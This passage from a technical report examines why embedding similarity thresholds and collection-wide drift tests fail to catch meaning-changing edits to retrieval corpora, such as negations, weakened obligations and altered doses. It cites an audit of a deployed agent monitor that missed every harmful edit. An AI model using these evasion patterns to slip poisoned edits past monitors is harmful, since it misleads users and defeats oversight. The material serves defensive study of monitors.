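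| Change to the sentence | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.922 | 0.913 |
| Typo | 0.858 | 0.829 |
| Antonym | 0.888 | 0.791 |
| Negated main verb | 0.973 | 0.812 |

In the version trained on questions and answers, negating the sentence moved the embedding less than any other change in the table, and a typo moved it most. This makes sense because "yes, it is safe" and "no, it is not safe" match a question about safety equally well. The paraphrase collections included NLI data, which often uses a negated sentence as an example of a contradiction, so training pushed the sentence and its negation apart. Models trained on a mixture of 32 datasets were again insensitive to negation. Frias's audit of deployed similarity thresholds likewise found that only some models could separate reversals from faithful rewrites.

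### Negation in newer models

Cao tested eight newer general-purpose models and two older ones on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the original's embedding was closer to the negation or to the other sentence in the pair. The negation was closer in 23% of cases when people had rated the pair as almost equivalent, and in 52% when they had rated it as roughly equivalent. A monitor that used such a model to rank revisions by cosine similarity would often score a reversal of meaning as a smaller change than a faithful rewording.

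A harder test combines negations with antonyms, so that "not unsafe" has to match "safe". The model must pick the correct paraphrase from three candidates. The eight newer models averaged 59%, and the two older ones were at chance (33%). The best model, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct, is built on a large language model and scored 82%. Size alone doesn't explain this result, since another model of about 7 billion parameters scored only 59%.

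### Numbers

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in one figure. For example, the two answers to "Who owns over 15% of the company?" were that an investor owns 20% and that she owns 5%. A model was correct if it put the right answer closer to the question. The models averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Those built on large language models averaged 56% and smaller ones 51%.

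Accuracy depended on the format of the number, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.8 and exactly 50% for four-digit whole numbers. NV-Embed-v2 had the best single result, 74.2% on numbers such as 0.8. Longer numbers tend to break into several tokens, with "1,100" becoming "1", "," and "100", which makes their size harder to recover. But writing numbers out as words helped only slightly, so tokenisation is unlikely to be the main problem. Additional training on financial text made no clear difference.

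This test is stricter than a monitor needs. To pass, a model has to place 20% closer than 5% to the phrase "over 15%", which requires comparing sizes. A model's embedding could change a lot when 5% becomes 20%, and the model could still fail. The low scores show that cosine similarity is a poor guide to magnitude, but they don't show that embeddings ignore digits.

A second experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to the monitoring problem. They wrote a sentence about a shareholding, filled in every whole number from 1 to 1,000, and compared the embeddings of versions with consecutive numbers. The cosines were all close to 1 for the full sentences and lower for the numbers alone. The models also did better on the question test when the researchers removed the financial context. Both results fit the dilution account, and these single sentences were much shorter than a typical chunk.

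### Word order and roles

If token vectors did not depend on position or context, swapping "quorbine" and "zelphate" in the dosing instruction would leave their average the same, and the cosine between the two versions would be 1. Real models take position into account, so the two versions get different embeddings. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* argues that these embeddings can't be reliably far apart if search is to work, because a text about a dog and a man must lie close to other texts about dogs and to other texts about men. When vectors have length 1 and are compared only by cosine, the best place for that text is near the sum of a "dog" vector and a "man" vector. The sum is the same in either order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" end up close together.

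The paper concludes from this that, for any fixed threshold, some reversed sentences will pass or some true paraphrases will fail. The argument adapts an earlier proof about models that match images to text, but the paper omits the full formal version for text. The argument shows only that such pairs exist, not how common they are.

The paper's experiment suggests that they are common, at least in small models. After ordinary training on questions and answers, sentences with a negation or a swapped role were about as similar to the original as a question is to its correct answer. Sentences with a reversed spatial relation, such as "left of" changed to "right of", had a cosine similarity to the original close to the maximum.

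### The detail is often still in the vector

Even when two texts have a cosine similarity near 1, their embeddings often preserve the difference between them, as work on reconstructing text from embeddings shows. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced Vec2Text, in which one model generates a text from a vector and another repeatedly revises it by comparing its embedding with the target. The method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, including any "not" or dose they contained.

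The method also works to some extent on recent commercial models. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied it to texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of revision. From the embeddings of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, they recovered 47.4% of health-related instructions and 24.5% of general ones exactly, ignoring capitalization. The health-related ones may have been easier because many begin with the same phrases. The study didn't measure how often numbers were recovered correctly, so it is unclear whether the method recovers doses as reliably as the rest of a sentence.

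Part of this success could come from guessing, since a model that knows the topic can fill in likely words. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results and then tried passwords, which are hard to guess from the topic. They recovered some, including hard ones. But they also found that the method is sensitive to text length, and the original paper tested nothing longer than 128 tokens. We therefore don't know how much detail anyone could recover from chunks of several hundred words.

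They also found that storing vectors with fewer bits (quantisation) made the text much harder to reconstruct, while search worked about as well as before. Much of the fine detail therefore seems to be stored in small differences between vectors, and search hardly uses those differences.

Cosine similarity gives no special weight to the dimensions that carry a particular detail. Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, compared different ways of turning the same sentence into a vector. In one model, Electra, the average of the token vectors was almost at right angles to the vector of a special start token, which would normally suggest unrelated texts. Yet the two did about equally well on a large set of language tests, and a program trained to detect sentence structure in one could also detect it in the other. These were general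 language models not trained for search, so the result may not fully apply to retrieval models.

Cao used the same idea to make models more sensitive to negation without retraining them. For each dimension of the embedding, he calculated how much that dimension helped to place a paraphrase closer to the original sentence than a negation, and gave the more helpful dimensions more weight. With weights learned from only 200 examples, average accuracy on the harder negation test rose from 59% to 74%. The embeddings hadn't changed, so they must already have contained the information about negation.

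The study by Deng and colleagues may contain similar evidence for numbers, although they interpret it differently. They trained a linear formula to predict the number in a sentence from its embedding, and scored it by adjusted R², a measure of how much of the variation a formula explains. They took higher scores to be better. Their scores run from 1.01 to 4.98, but a formula that explains all of the variation scores only 1. The usual adjustment breaks down when an embedding has more dimensions than there are test sentences, and it then gives higher scores to worse predictions.

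If the paper used the standard adjusted R² formula and 300 test sentences, as its description implies, undoing the adjustment gives an ordinary R² of roughly 0.88 for text-embedding-3-small and slightly below zero for MiniLM-L6. This reverses the published ranking. Some embeddings therefore seem to keep a good deal of numerical information. Some of that information could come from context, however, because price-to-earnings ratios and percentage stakes tend to have values of different sizes.

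### The cost of a more sensitive embedding

Because training data matters so much, an obvious remedy is to train on pairs that differ in one decisive word. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* tested this by training two versions of each of four models. One version was trained on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, a dataset of questions and answers. The other was trained on a mixture in which 19% of the examples taught it to separate a sentence from a copy with a negation, a swapped role or a reversed spatial relation.

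The researchers then measured how well both versions searched collections absent from their training data. The table gives nDCG@10 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Model | Ordinary training | With altered sentences | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
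| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

All four got worse at search, and their sensitivity improved unevenly. The cosines for negations and spatial reversals fell clearly, but swapped roles remained hard to separate from other pairs. Petcu and colleagues mention earlier work in which training on NevIR, a negation dataset, similarly lowered performance on MS MARCO, a standard search benchmark.

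The direction of the loss is more certain than its size. A typical training run took about four minutes, and the 40% figure comes from the one medium-sized model, so it may reflect how that model was trained more than a general limit. The format of the extra examples may also have contributed, because each one paired a sentence with an identical copy of itself as the correct match, which doesn't train a model to connect questions with answers. A longer run with better examples might reduce the loss, but the experiment didn't test that.

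Cao's reweighting involved a smaller trade-off. Weights learned from simple negations raised accuracy on that task by 4.7 points for the newer models, while agreement with human similarity ratings fell by only about one point. He didn't measure the effect on search. He recommends using the weights only for tasks that depend on negation and the original embeddings for everything else.

Another option is to compare the token vectors before pooling. In the four-model experiment, a small network trained on the grid of cosines between every token of one sentence and every token of the other gave altered sentences much lower scores than the pooled embeddings did. A simpler method that averages the best match for each token still scored them as nearly identical, because almost every word in an altered sentence has a close match in the original.

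## Can a similarity threshold catch edits that change meaning?

The simplest monitor based on embeddings compares each revised text with its earlier version. It embeds both, computes their cosine similarity and raises an alarm if the result is below a fixed cut-off τ:

$$\text{alarm if}\quad \cos(e_{\text{old}},\, e_{\text{new}}) < \tau$$

Many tools use drift (1 minus the cosine) instead, so an alarm at a drift above 0.4 is the same as an alarm at a cosine below 0.6. The rule is easy to add because it uses the retrieval system's existing embedding model. An operator who has kept the old vector doesn't need the old text.

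In tests so far, a similarity threshold has been bad at separating edits that change meaning from harmless ones. Cosine similarity depends mostly on how much of the wording changed, and an edit that reverses the meaning can change fewer words than a harmless revision.

### Why moving the cut-off doesn't help

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about research grants, which says that additional funding "may be available". Adding "very well" after "may" hardly changes the meaning, and the new sentence has a cosine of 0.96 with the original. Adding "not" in the same place reverses the meaning, but the cosine is 0.98. A cut-off of 0.97 would flag the first edit and miss the second. A cut-off of 0.99 would flag both, and one of 0.95 would flag neither.

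If a bad match scores at least as high as a good match, every similarity threshold that accepts the good one also accepts the bad one. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes this point about semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is similar enough to an old one. The same applies to a document monitor, where a threshold can work only if nearly all harmless edits score higher than nearly all harmful ones.

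An operator also can't reuse one model's cut-off for another, because unrelated texts score much higher in some models than in others. In *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026), a cut-off of 0.55 is a reasonable test of similarity for MiniLM, but random pairs of questions average 0.69 to 0.76 with gte-base, so almost any two questions would pass.

### An audit of a monitor in use

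The most direct test of such a monitor is Frias's audit from August 2026. The monitor, part of a working AI agent system, checked whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same as the original and raised an alarm when the cosine fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that changed an instruction's meaning, and it raised no alarms. The cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997. The edits included the earlier example in which "withhold" became "administer", with a cosine of 0.9608.

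A higher cut-off would have produced alarms, but often for harmless edits. The test also included 15 harmless rewrites, whose cosine similarities of 0.869 to 0.993 fell well inside the range of the harmful edits. Frias measured the overlap with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of harmful edits flagged and the share of harmless edits not flagged. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores 0.5, and the similarity monitor never scored above 0.58, even with its cut-off tuned on the test data.

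The edits came from two sets, the first with 26 harmful edits and 5 harmless rewrites, and the second with 30 harmful edits and 10 harmless rewrites. The second set was written in a separate session without access to the first set or the code, but not by an independent person. The table gives the AUROC for each kind of edit. Values below 0.5 mean the harmful edits tended to have higher cosine similarities than the harmless rewrites.

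| Kind of edit | First set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the first set, every weakened obligation had a higher cosine similarity than every harmless rewrite. Results for changed quantities were almost as bad, which is worrying for a collection of dosing rules. Results for negation, the best-known weakness of embeddings, were only slightly below chance. The exact values are rough because there were so few harmless rewrites, but the order of the kinds of edit is similar in both sets.

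### Separating wording from meaning

Wording is a confounder in these results, a second factor that varies along with meaning. Reversals in Frias's examples keep far more of the original words than full rewrites do, so a detector that measured only wording would rank the two groups backwards. A detector that responded to meaning, but more strongly to wording, might do the same, so these results don't show that the embeddings ignored meaning.

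To separate the two, Frias built a test in which each original instruction has four variants. Here is the same design applied to the invented sentence "Do not give quorbine to patients with kidney failure", with the Jaccard index in brackets:

| | Mostly the same words | Mostly different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Do not give quorbine to patients in kidney failure" (0.80) | "Never administer quorbine in renal failure" (0.15) |
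| Opposite meaning | "Give quorbine to patients with kidney failure" (0.78) | "Always administer quorbine in renal failure" (0.15) |

A balanced test compares the two variants within each column, where the overlap is about the same and only the meaning differs. Comparing the bottom-left variant with the top-right one is a naive test because meaning and wording change together.

Frias tested seven embedding models, in nine configurations, on two tasks. One was to tell whether two hypotheses were distinct, and the other whether a constraint had survived a rewrite. He wrote ten originals for each task, which gave 80 pairs in total. In the naive comparison, the AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.04 in the other five. In the balanced comparison, it ranged from 0.440 to 0.815.

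So most of the apparent reversal came from the design of the test. Some models respond to meaning when the wording is held constant. On pairs that shared most of their words, the two strongest models, bge and mxbai, scored between 0.79 and 0.90 across the two tasks. The audited monitor's configuration, a nomic model with its vectors shortened to 256 numbers, scored 0.535 and 0.440 in the balanced comparison. Using the full-length vectors gave 0.490 and 0.550, so the shortening doesn't explain the failure.

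Frias also misread his own results because of this confounder. He had found that reversals moved the embedding less than full rewrites in all 180 comparisons, and he briefly treated this as a main result. A later review of his claims showed that it came from the difference in overlap. When overlap was equal, reversals moved the embedding *more* than faithful variants in 29 of 36 comparisons.

A single cut-off doesn't work well even with a good model. The best cut-off for pairs that shared most of their words differed from the best one for heavily reworded pairs by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Frias also took five cut-offs from real tools or a vendor's advice and tested each on all nine configurations and both tasks. The median balanced accuracy was 0.525, and the best of the 90 results was 0.700.

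The balanced comparison is better for choosing an embedding model, but for predicting how a monitor will perform, the mix of edits should resemble the collection's real revisions. If most harmless revisions are full rewrites, the naive result will be closer to the monitor's actual performance. If most are corrected typos, a cosine threshold will look better, because those edits also barely change the embedding. Frias didn't measure this mix in a real document collection.

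The audit is small, with ten pairs per task in each cell of the design, so most of the individual balanced results are statistically compatible with chance. One model generated the pairs under one operator, one annotator labelled them, and Frias tested only one deployed system from end to end. All the texts are short software or clinical instructions, and longer chunks would probably be harder to monitor.

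### Repairs that failed on new text

Frias also tried to fix the monitor. He tuned the first two repairs on the balanced pairs, then tested them on the two audit sets without further tuning.

Using a stronger embedding model did not fix the monitor. With mxbai, one of the two strongest models in the balanced test, it scored 0.485 on the first set and 0.433 on the separately written one. These appear to be balanced accuracies, so both are slightly worse than never raising an alarm. This failure was predictable, because harmful edits in the audit's sets follow the natural pattern of keeping most of the words. The model's ability to detect reversals when word overlap is equal doesn't help much with such a large difference in overlap between harmful and harmless edits.

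Frias tried a more promising repair, a formula that used both the cosine and the Jaccard index so that a high cosine would count for less when two texts shared most of their words. He expected this to work, but although it scored 0.750 on the first set, it scored 0.533 on the separately written set.

This seems to have happened because the relationship between wording and meaning changed between the two sets. The harmless rewrites in the first set had Jaccard indices between 0.11 and 0.50, mostly below those of the harmful edits. In the second set they ranged from 0.06 to 0.79, so low overlap was no longer a good sign that an edit was harmless. The first score was also fragile because the set had only five harmless rewrites, each accounting for ten points of balanced accuracy. A team that tested this repair only on its own examples could easily have deployed it.

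The third repair replaced cosine similarity with a natural language inference model, which processes both texts together. Its AUROC was 0.831 on the first set and 0.533 on the second. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the model could still be moderately useful on that set. But the results do show that a good score on one set of edits may not carry over to another.

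A different distance formula can't repair the rule if it depends only on the cosine. Frias examined one pipeline that moved its embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that some researchers use for data with a tree-like structure. The pipeline did this after training, to vectors u and v that all had length 1. For any curvature c > 0, the new distance is

$$d_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}\,\operatorname{arcosh}\!\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\sinh^2(2\sqrt{c})\,\lVert u-v\rVert^2\right)$$

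The new distance always grows with the ordinary distance between u and v, which always grows as the cosine falls. The pipeline therefore ranked every pair exactly as the cosine had. Any cut-off on the new distance has an equivalent cut-off on the cosine that produces the same alarms and the same mistakes.

### What independent tests found

Several other tests support the main finding, though some have the same confounder. Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* that a model could match experts' similarity ratings well and still fail to distinguish contradictory sentences from very similar ones.

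Adeola (2026) gives a much larger example in *Focus On Facts*. A language model wrote two versions of each of 8,327 test passages, one with a single altered fact and one a faithful rewrite. The altered copies had an average cosine similarity of 0.9919 with the originals, and the faithful rewrites averaged 0.8269. The altered copy scored higher than the rewrite in 99.58% of cases, and the AUROC was 0.007. A cut-off between the two averages, such as 0.90, would flag the typical faithful rewrite and pass the typical altered copy.

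This is close to Frias's naive comparison, but the difference in wording is even larger. The passages and their altered copies averaged 116 words, while the rewrites averaged 574. The gap between the two cosines grew with the length of the rewrites. The test confirms that differences in wording can affect a similarity score more than differences in meaning, but it can't show how well the model would do with rewrites of normal length. Adeola then trained the model to place the rewrites closer than the altered copies. The AUROC rose to 0.40, still below chance, and the altered copy still scored higher in about 71% of cases.

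*RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) tested 174 altered versions of 12 passages written in the style of government documents, each with changed numbers. The average cosine similarity between the altered versions and the originals was 0.9989 for one model and 0.9979 for another. An alarm that fires at a drift of 0.05 or more would have caught none of the changes. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 would have caught one change with the first model and three with the second.

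The size of a numerical change had almost no effect on drift. With the first model, average drift was 0.0011 both for numbers that changed by less than 1% and for numbers that more than doubled. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left a cosine similarity of 0.99983. An operator therefore can't assume that a threshold will catch even the worst errors. Patil's experiment included no harmless edits, so it didn't measure a false-alarm rate.

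The strongest opposing evidence comes from Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*. They converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, altered the graphs by, for example, negating a verb or swapping two roles, and generated new sentences from them. They then tested whether 29 embedding models gave the altered sentence a lower cosine similarity to the original than they gave a true paraphrase. The paraphrases had an average Jaccard index of 0.90 with the original in one collection and 0.40 in the other. The table gives the AUROC for five of the models.

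| Model | Paraphrases with overlap of 0.90 | Paraphrases with overlap of 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-t5-large | 0.946 | 0.786 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.947 | 0.686 |
| nomic-embed-text-v1.5 | 0.881 | 0.642 |
| LaBSE | 0.959 | 0.536 |
| komninos | 0.868 | 0.362 |

All 29 models did better when the paraphrases kept more of the original words, as expected from the confounder. LaBSE scored highest in the first collection but near chance in the second. Most models still scored above 0.5 in the second, including nomic-embed-text-v1.5, the model used in the monitor that Frias audited. That collection has more than 11,000 examples, so the result is hard to dismiss as chance.

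The test was probably easier than Frias's. Two annotators judged between 34% and 45% of the generated sentences less fluent than the original, and some sentences garbled names, so a low cosine could partly reflect bad wording. Li and colleagues kept only sentences that an NLI model classified with high confidence as contradicting the original, which would exclude many subtle changes. When they used less clear-cut changes instead, the best model's AUROC fell from 0.786 to 0.695. None of their five kinds of edit targeted numbers or obligations, the two worst kinds in Frias's audit.

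Li and colleagues conclude that negations and antonyms confuse the models most, but their figures may not support this. They list 29.2% for negation, 31.0% for antonyms, 20.8% for swapped roles, 10.3% for deleted details and 8.7% for broader terms such as "animal" for "snake". These add up to 100%, so they appear to be each kind's share of all errors, and a kind of edit can have a larger share simply because it is more common.

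Negations made up about 37% of the test sentences but only 29% of the errors, while swapped roles made up 16% of the sentences and 21% of the errors. If this reading is right, swapped roles were the hardest kind of edit and negation the easiest. This would fit Frias's finding that negation isn't the worst case, and Cao's finding that newer models usually place a sentence nearer to a close paraphrase than to its negation.

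A well-chosen model can often separate clear reversals of meaning from paraphrases with similar wording, so these tests don't show that embeddings can't detect meaning. But a fixed cut-off still fails when harmless edits vary widely in how much they reword the text, and none of the tests provides good evidence that models can detect changed numbers. Deng and colleagues also found near-chance accuracy on numbers, though on a harder task.

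### The same rule in other components

Retrieval systems often use cosine cut-offs for tasks that people don't think of as monitoring. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building such systems, includes a filter that removes a document as redundant if its cosine similarity with another is above 0.95. On Frias's test pairs, this filter removed the document that disagreed with the other in 20 to 90% of cases, depending on the embedding model.

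A filter that removes similar chunks could hide the evidence of a bad edit. Suppose someone changes "5 mg" to "50 mg" in one stored chunk, and an overlapping chunk still has the old dose. A reader or language model that sees both chunks can detect the conflict. The filter may remove one of them first, and it can't determine which dose is correct.

LlamaIndex, another toolkit, has an evaluator that accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to a reference answer is at least 0.8. On the same test pairs, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers. An operator who relied on it to check the system after an update could therefore miss a reversed instruction in the output as well as in the corpus. Frias examined the developers' own tests for four such components and found that none included a pair of texts with similar wording but conflicting meanings. Adding a few such pairs would expose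 the problem with little effort.

Raising the similarity cut-off in a semantic cache reduces errors, but the cache then answers far fewer questions. In *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026), raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 on a dataset of chatbot questions cut the error rate from 11.4% to 2.7%, but the share of questions the cache could answer fell from 99.7% to 36.1%. On short search queries, the error rate fell from 34.3% to 1.4% and the share answered from 85.6% to 10.9%. Similarly, raising the cut-off in a document monitor would produce many more alarms about harmless revisions.

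### A cut-off just above the noise

An operator could keep raising the cut-off until it flags every drift larger than the noise. Embedding the same text twice can give slightly different vectors, for instance on different hardware. Suppose this never lowers the cosine by more than 0.000001 on a particular system, and the operator sets the alarm to flag any drop just above that size or larger.

This monitor would catch most of the edits that the others missed. The dilution formula from the previous section predicts that changing one token in 200 lowers the cosine by 0.0000125, more than ten times the assumed noise. The $50,000 change in Patil's test lowered it by 0.00017, or 170 times the noise, so a sufficiently strict cut-off would detect it. Patil describes the result as a proof that no embedding-based defence can detect such changes, but the argument applies only when the passage is long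 enough for the cut-off used.

However, a corrected comma or a harmless synonym also changes a token, and would usually set off the alarm too. The size of the drift wouldn't help to separate these edits from changes of meaning, because it mostly reflects how much text was reworded and where, so the monitor would now detect only whether the text had changed.

A cryptographic hash is a better way than an embedding to check whether a text has changed at all. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 32-byte fingerprint that in practice changes completely if any byte of the text changes. An embedding of 256 numbers at the usual 32 bits each takes up 1,024 bytes, and computing it means running a neural network. A hash also needs no similarity threshold, since two fingerprints either match or they don't.

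The strict cosine check can still miss edits that a hash would catch. The model that Adeola used truncates text to 1,024 tokens, so an edit after that point doesn't change the vector. Some models also convert all text to lower case, which makes "5 mM" (millimolar, a concentration) identical to "5 mm" (millimetres). If the operator switches to a new embedding model, the system must embed the trusted text again before it can compare vectors, whereas a hash of the text remains valid.

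The cosine check is still useful if old vectors are the only record left, as when an operator has a backup of last year's index but no copy of the text and no hashes. The operator could embed today's chunks with the same model and compare them with the old vectors to see which ones had probably changed, as long as the chunk boundaries had stayed the same. Finding out what the changes were could be difficult without the old text.

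## Can statistics over the whole collection reveal a few edited documents?

A drift test can check whether all of today's embeddings and last month's could come from the same distribution, instead of examining documents one at a time. Developers mainly use such tests to notice when the text reaching a model no longer resembles its training data. The tests don't require matching old chunks to new ones, and they reduce a large corpus to a few numbers.

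Drift tests can reveal a change that affects much of a collection, such as one caused by a faulty parser. A few small edits barely affect the results, because the unchanged documents dominate every average.

### How drift tests work

The simplest test measures how far the mean vector has moved. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) calls this centroid drift, the distance between the mean embedding before a change and the mean after it:

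$$\Delta = \lVert \mu_{\text{pre}} - \mu_{\text{post}} \rVert$$

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test works on one dimension at a time. For every value z, it compares the shares of old and new vectors whose entry in that dimension is at most z, and it records the largest gap. With 1,000 dimensions, testing each at the usual 5% level would produce about 50 false alarms. Analysts therefore often use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests.

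Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) takes all dimensions together. It uses a kernel k, a function that equals 1 for two identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If S is the average value of k over all pairs of different vectors of a given kind, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = S_{\text{old, old}} + S_{\text{new, new}} - 2\,S_{\text{old, new}}$$

The first two terms are the average similarity within each set, and the third subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms nearly cancel.

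A permutation test then checks whether the observed MMD is larger than chance would produce. It pools the vectors, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only ten of the 1,000 shuffles give an MMD at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is about 0.01.

*ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) points out that the computation MMD requires grows with the square of the number of vectors. Comparing two sets of 100,000 vectors would require a table of 40 billion similarities, which is a good reason to test samples instead.

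### Fifty edits among 100,000 chunks

Suppose edits move the embeddings of 50 chunks in a corpus of 100,000 by 0.1 each. This assumption makes the edits easier to detect, since the dilution formula predicts a movement of only 0.005 when one token in 200 changes. Even so, the mean vector moves by at most 50 × 0.1 / 100,000 = 0.00005, and by less if the chunks move in different directions.

Suppose the monitor uses a random sample of 10,000 chunks, and chunks typically lie at a distance of 1 from the mean. The sample mean will then miss the true mean by about 1/√10,000 = 0.01, which is 200 times the effect of the edits. This error falls only with the square root of the sample size, so reducing it to 0.00005, the size of the edits' effect, would take 400 million independent chunks.

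However far the 50 chunks move, they can change the share of vectors below any value by at most 0.0005, which limits the other two tests. Even when it compares all 100,000 old vectors with all 100,000 new ones, a KS test on 1,000 dimensions with the Bonferroni correction needs a gap of about 0.0103, so it can't detect a change until more than 1,000 chunks have changed. The true MMD² can't exceed 0.0000005, even if somebody replaces all 50 chunks with unrelated text, and sampling noise would hide a value that small.

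The absence of an alarm is therefore no evidence that the corpus is intact. The power of a test is the probability that it raises an alarm when a change of a given size has occurred. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating power for the smallest change that matters, and treating the absence of an alarm as uninformative if the power is below 0.80. In the example, a test of the sample mean with a 5% false-alarm rate would have a power just over 5%.

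Computing the mean from every vector removes sampling noise, but ordinary additions to the corpus still move the mean. If an operator adds 100 unrelated chunks, each at a distance of 1 from the mean, the mean moves by about 0.0001, twice as far as the 50 edits move it.

An edit moves the mean of a small group more than that of a large one. *Ghost Echoes* calculates centroid drift only over the top results for a query. If one of ten retrieved chunks moves by 0.1, their mean moves by 0.01. However, the monitor can detect the edit only if one of its queries retrieves that chunk.

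### What published drift tests detected

Published experiments mostly involve much larger changes. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) distorted or removed images in test sets, then measured how often drift tests detected the changes. With 1,000 test images, the best KS method detected 84% of the shifts that affected all the images, but only 54% of those that affected 10%. They suggest looking for individual outliers instead when only 10% of the data is abnormal. In the example above, 0.05% of the data is abnormal.

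The tests also flagged a harmless difference in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Its standard training and test sets are supposed to be a random split, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right.

Sodar and Sekseria (2023), in *Detecting Covariate Drift in Text Data Using Document Embeddings and Dimensionality Reduction*, ran a similar experiment on news. They compared a reference set of 15,000 articles with no sports news to sets of 5,000 articles with 0 to 100% sports news, drawing five sets at each level. The table gives average p-values, with values below 0.05 counted as drift. By 25% sports news, every average was 0.00.

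| Text representation | Test | No sports | 10% sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, a neural language model | KS | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| BERT | MMD | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Doc2Vec, an older neural method | KS | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Doc2Vec | MMD | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF), compressed | KS | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF), compressed | MMD | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With compressed word counts, MMD signalled drift even when there was none. The paper doesn't explain why, but the compression may have fitted the reference articles so closely that any new articles looked different. The BERT results are good, though 10% here means 500 whole articles on a topic missing from the reference set.

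*Uncovering Drift in Textual Data* (Khaki, Aditya and colleagues, 2023) simulated drift by changing the proportions of two classes of text, such as positive and negative reviews. It also tracked a shopping classifier at Amazon for about three years and found that the classifier's AUROC tended to fall in months when MMD was high (a correlation of −0.65). The tests are good at detecting this kind of broad change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) found that KS tests with the Bonferroni correction work very well when the mean shifts in every dimension, but its simulation shifted the whole distribution.

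None of these experiments planted small edits in existing documents. Zakharov and colleagues tested a newer method, which counts how often a vector's nearest neighbours come from its own set, on detecting machine-written text and unsupported answers. It would probably not detect small edits, because if the monitor pools the old and new versions of a corpus, the nearest neighbour of a lightly edited chunk is its own old version, just as it is for an unchanged chunk.

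A collection-wide statistic is more useful when the same edit occurs many times and the statistic measures what the edit changes. For example, counting "gender" and "sex" in the old and new versions of the US federal health datasets would have revealed that the text had changed, even if the average embedding had barely changed.

### Comparing each chunk with its own past

If the operator has kept the old vectors and knows which chunk each belongs to, the monitor can subtract every chunk's old vector from its new one. This removes the differences between chunks, which caused the sampling noise. In the example, 99,950 of the results are zero apart from computing noise, and 50 have a length of 0.1.

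The previous section assumed that computing noise lowers the cosine by at most 0.000001, which corresponds to a distance of 0.0014. Each of the 50 edits would move its document about 70 times as far. But this comparison repeats the single-pair check, and Frias found that the distance a document moves is a poor indicator of whether an edit changed its meaning.

Statistics over the collection can still help if the noise is larger, for example because the operator stored the old vectors with fewer bits. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014) reviews problems in which most measurements come from one distribution and a small share come from another. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* provides a test for such problems. The test converts each measurement into a p-value and checks whether too many of the p-values are small.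 If nothing has changed, about 100 of 100,000 chunks should have a p-value below 0.001, give or take 10. If 150 do, some chunks have probably changed, although the test doesn't identify which ones.

The theory also shows how small a shift such a test could detect. *Large-scale inference with block structure* (2019) assumes normally distributed noise and a shift of √(2r ln n) standard deviations in each affected measurement. If a share n^(−β) of the n measurements is affected and β lies between 1/2 and 3/4, detection becomes possible once r exceeds β − 1/2. For 50 edits among 100,000 measurements, β is 0.66, so the shift must exceed about 1.9 standard deviations. A single chunk would need a shift of four or five standard deviations to stand out from the largest chance values. The limit of 1.9 strictly applies only to extremely large collections. The test also assumes that the operator knows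 the noise distribution, and harmless edits would trigger it too.

### Filters that look for unusual documents

Other filters examine each document for signs that somebody planted it. Most of them are designed for inserted documents, not edited ones. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) surveys defences and lists only one system aimed at edits by insiders, Patil's RAGShield.

Xian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, look for outliers among the embeddings. They start with a set of clean documents, whose embeddings have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and give a new document x the score

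$$s(x) = (x-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

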